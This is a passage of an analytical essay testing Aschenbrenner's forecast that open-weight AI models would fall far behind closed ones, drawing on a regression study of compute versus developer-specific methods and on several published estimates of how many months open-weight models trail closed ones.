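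Meta also stopped giving its best models away. Customers can use Muse Wonder only through Meta's service, at $4 per million input tokens, and Muse Wonder Full only with a subscription to its coding product. Meta had already grown more secretive while Llama 4 was its main model, and its transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Aschenbrenner expected open developers to struggle because they would lack the methods. Meta could afford to find the methods but kept the results to itself, so open models still lost one of their richest backers.

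### Compute or secrets

Meta is one company. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure across the whole industry how much private methods matter compared with computing power. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer:

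ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. C is training compute and β₀ is a constant. The term δ is the same for all models from one period and captures shared progress. The term ν, the "secret sauce", is the same for all models from one developer. The term ε captures whatever is particular to a single model.

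The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. Shared progress over the whole period adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so it had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18% of the differences between models to the developer, and more in some subsamples. Compute explains about a third of the differences across all 809 models, but 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The frontier estimate comes from breaking down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, which alone would account for more than the whole improvement.

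Private methods matter much more for small models. Microsoft got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would from 61 times as much, while DeepSeek's multiple was only 2.3. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, with shared and private progress contributing about equally. But "secret sauce" here includes using stronger models as teachers, so some of the private advantage probably comes from distillation rather than secret methods.

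The frontier result is only indirect evidence on Aschenbrenner's claim, because it compares a model from 2023 with one from 2025 and his claim concerns labs competing at the same time. The developer effects are closer to his question. Converted into compute, they imply that OpenAI is about twice as efficient as Meta across the full sample, but the margin of error is so wide that OpenAI's own effect could be zero. In a separate fit to 61 larger models from major developers, the same conversion puts OpenAI within a factor of two of Anthropic, four times ahead of Google and about thirty times ahead of Meta. The last figure is as large as the advantage Aschenbrenner predicted, but it predates Llama 4, is very rough, and can't distinguish a secret method from better data or better engineering.

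Another weakness is that closed labs don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model from a lab known for its enormous data centre. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, the contribution of compute to the frontier gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1 log-odds, which is still most of the total gain of 2.5. Dropping the models with such estimates also left compute as the main driver.

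The study's most serious limit is that it mostly leaves out the developments Aschenbrenner's argument is about. It calculates compute as six times parameters times training tokens, which omits reinforcement learning and the time a model spends thinking. Mertens and colleagues therefore excluded ten reasoning models, including o1. When they put them back, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Private methods also mattered somewhat more on a test of competition maths. Both results hint that private methods matter more for reasoning, but the sample ends in March 2025 and can't confirm this.

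Only rough comparisons are available for later models. Epoch AI's speculative estimates give Grok 4 between seven and eight times the training compute of GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. If the estimates are even roughly right, OpenAI had methods, data or skill that made up for that difference in compute. xAI still got within a few months of OpenAI by using more compute, so even a valuable secret did not stop a well-funded rival from making progress.

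Chinese labs can't make up the difference that way. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at around ten times and the resulting lead at about seven months. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, a tenfold gap equals a full year of progress, which is more than enough to account for that lead without algorithmic secrets.

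## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The strong form of Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that open-weight models would by now trail closed ones by at least a year. Most published measurements put the gap between two and ten months, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

### How to calculate a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi's lag at release was 64 days.

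By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and it was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it is always shortest when measured on release day. Even the release date is debatable. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying the model on 23 October through Moonshot's paid service, so anyone who didn't need the weights could use it 52 days after Fable 5.1.

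### The starting point in 2024

The weak form of the forecast compares the lag in later years with the lag in 2024, but measurements of the 2024 lag differ widely. Epoch AI put it at about a year at the time, while Raschka's series puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024.

Both figures are reasonable, because the best models improved little between early 2023 and mid-2024. In the scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, GPT-4 had 126 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model 15 months later, had 130. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. About two months later, Llama 3.1 405B came out with 128 points, close enough to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Epoch AI to treat them as level. A three-point gain had cut the open-weight lag from more than a year to almost nothing.

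Aschenbrenner published his essay between those two releases, so the weak form of his claim has no firm baseline. Open-weight models have since trailed closed ones by less than 14 months, but mostly by more than 71 days.

Llama 3.1 405B was also unusual. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, more than the 2.7 × 10²⁵ it estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model of April 2026, was trained with about a quarter as many operations as Llama. Open-weight models caught up in 2024 because a rich company outspent its closed rivals and released the model openly. Meta no longer releases the weights of its best models.

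### Measurements since 2025

Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. It used a lenient test, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Six months looks closer to the truth, because the gap in ability was 8 points and closed models, at their recent pace of 14 points a year, would need nearly seven months to gain that much.

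Contributors to LessWrong compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which had private questions. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long it took an open-weight model to pass each threshold after a closed model first did.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open-weight and closed models using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long a human expert would need. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open-weight models trail by log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months.

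Other studies have looked at single skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for hacking and for a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months (7 points) |
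| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| LessWrong, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
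| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### Why the measurements differ

The largest difference is between public and private benchmarks. A developer can train its model on problems that closely resemble a public test, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. Private tests have their own bias. The people who run them often rent open-weight models from outside hosts to avoid sending their questions to the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed developers may also have had access to part of the "private" material. The true lag is probably between the two LessWrong figures.

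The gap between open and closed models can depend on the test, as shown by the results Amazon (2026) published when it released Ergo, its own open-weight model, on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On a test that Amazon built from tasks in its own businesses and keeps out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, GPT-6 Astra 80.8, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon's engineers know this kind of work, so the test may favour Ergo, but Amazon had no obvious reason to make its product look worse than Opus and Astra. Kimi still beat GPT-5.5, which scored 55.3 and came out about six and a half months before Kimi's weights. Kimi's lag on this test is therefore shorter than six and a half months, unless a closed model that Amazon didn't test reached Kimi's score before GPT-5.5 came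 out.

The gap also depends on the skill tested. AISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has few simulations of this kind and gives the second result less weight. Lyptus Research found a similar gap of 5.7 months using 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder.

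Open models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's figure of a four to seven month lag, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps AISI had recorded only two months before GLM-5.2's release.

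Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for a single breakthrough. Raschka estimates that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 130 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a harder mix of tests, on which the original R1 fell 12 points short. By that measure, DeepSeek did not catch up until it released an updated R1 in May 2025, after eight and a half months.

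Release dates can also make the gap change sharply. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, above GPT-6 Astra and three points below Opus 5.5. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead on Raschka's index by then, so new closed models probably explain much of the change. But Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in its main index, which could explain some of it.

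### Whether the lag is growing

The evidence is mixed on whether the lag keeps growing, as it would if rivals were "stuck". The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank, after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the increase means little because the first estimate had an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch changed its method between the two.

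Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the gap moves in cycles. A closed lab finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They count three eras, for early scaling, reasoning and agents, and report that open-weight models caught up with each era's first closed model twice as fast each time. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

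Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. By that measure, the lag fell from eight and a half months but did not halve. There is better evidence for the cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up. Aschenbrenner described the first half well, but he expected catching up to take years unless somebody stole the secret.

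Moonshot doesn't look stuck. Its Kimi K3 trailed closed models by 95 days when the weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with much more compute spent on later training stages, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot has an interest in crediting its own training, and American officials and companies accuse it of distillation. Still, Aschenbrenner expected outsiders to find reinforcement learning at this scale hardest.

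### Unreleased models

All these lags compare publicly available models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources, who say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model that seemed to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

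Nobody outside the labs can calculate how far open models trail a model with no published scores, but the time labs hold models back gives a rough idea of how much to add to the measured lag. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable. Adding 114 days raises Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, and the lag on private benchmarks from 8 to 10 months to 12 to 14. The private-benchmark figure would then meet the one-year minimum in the strong form of the claim.

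I think that second sum is too generous to Aschenbrenner. It adds the longest public estimate to a guess about one model that Anthropic considered unusually dangerous. Open-weight developers also finish training some time before they release, and that time should be subtracted from the total. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April, it expected other companies to release comparable models within 6 to 18 months. So the strong form could still be true of the labs' internal models. But part of that lead would come from the labs' caution about releasing models, and a rival could know all their methods and still be behind.

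### Open or Chinese

The best open-weight models since R1 have come from Chinese developers, so comparing open and closed models largely means comparing China and America too. Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, so they would probably trail even if they kept their weights private. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on the ECI in September 2025, while an open-weight Qwen3 model the company had released two months earlier scored 145.8. The scores are too uncertain to rank the two, but the closed model wasn't far ahead.

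American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones. The highest-scoring American one, Amazon's Ergo, has 323 points on Raschka's index, a score Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release. Amazon has far more money than the Chinese lab Moonshot, so lack of funds probably doesn't explain the lag. Amazon may have had other priorities, since it presents Ergo as one of the fastest and cheapest models available.

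OpenAI offers a cleaner test because it has made both kinds of model. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025 and scored 140.8 on the ECI. GPT-5 followed two days later and scored 150. OpenAI's o1 had passed the open-weight model's score eight months earlier. OpenAI had access to its own secrets, so the gap reflects what it chose to build and give away. Some of the lag between open and closed models elsewhere may have the same cause.

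### How large an advantage the lag represents

To compare a lag in months with the ten- to hundredfold advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted, we can use his growth rates, which add up to about one OOM of effective compute a year. The advantage is then

advantage = 10^(lag in months / 12)

| Lag | Advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
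| 175 days (Ergo at release) | 3 times |
| 7 months | 4 times |
| 10 months | 7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | 100 times |

On this scale, even the longest public estimate falls below the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. The conversion is rough because a lag combines differences in compute, methods and release dates, and it depends heavily on the growth rate. ECI scores have risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived. If effective compute growth had sped up to two OOMs a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of nearly 5 times, and a ten-month lag nearly 50 times. But scores could also have risen faster because each tenfold increase in effective compute now adds more points, in which case the table's figures would still hold.

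The advantage in the table includes computing power, whereas Aschenbrenner expected an advantage of ten to a hundred times from secret methods alone. If American labs have ten times the compute but a total advantage of only two to seven times, Chinese developers must be getting more out of each unit of compute, through efficient methods, distillation or both. A large American lead in methods is therefore unlikely.

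### The dispute over the verdict

In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marked the forecast wrong because the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind and much cheaper. Its author says that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text and that Claude helped gather the evidence, so the grade is best read as one person's opinion.

A commenter on the post thought the forecast was wrong, but not clearly wrong. The commenter argued that open models were still far behind and that investors wouldn't be putting so much money into closed labs unless they expected the lead to last. The post's author agreed that "open source fades" could be false without settling whether the lead would last. But the author replied that if anyone can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, keeping the methods secret gains America some time without denying China the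 capability.

The author's reply is convincing. A lead of a few months can be very profitable if the lab keeps renewing it, so the investment doesn't show that rivals can't follow. Closed labs also offer more than high test scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

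The scorecard's word "fades" is stronger than the weak form of the forecast. Open models haven't faded. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, had open weights, according to Mozilla. Seven of the eight were Chinese. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest.
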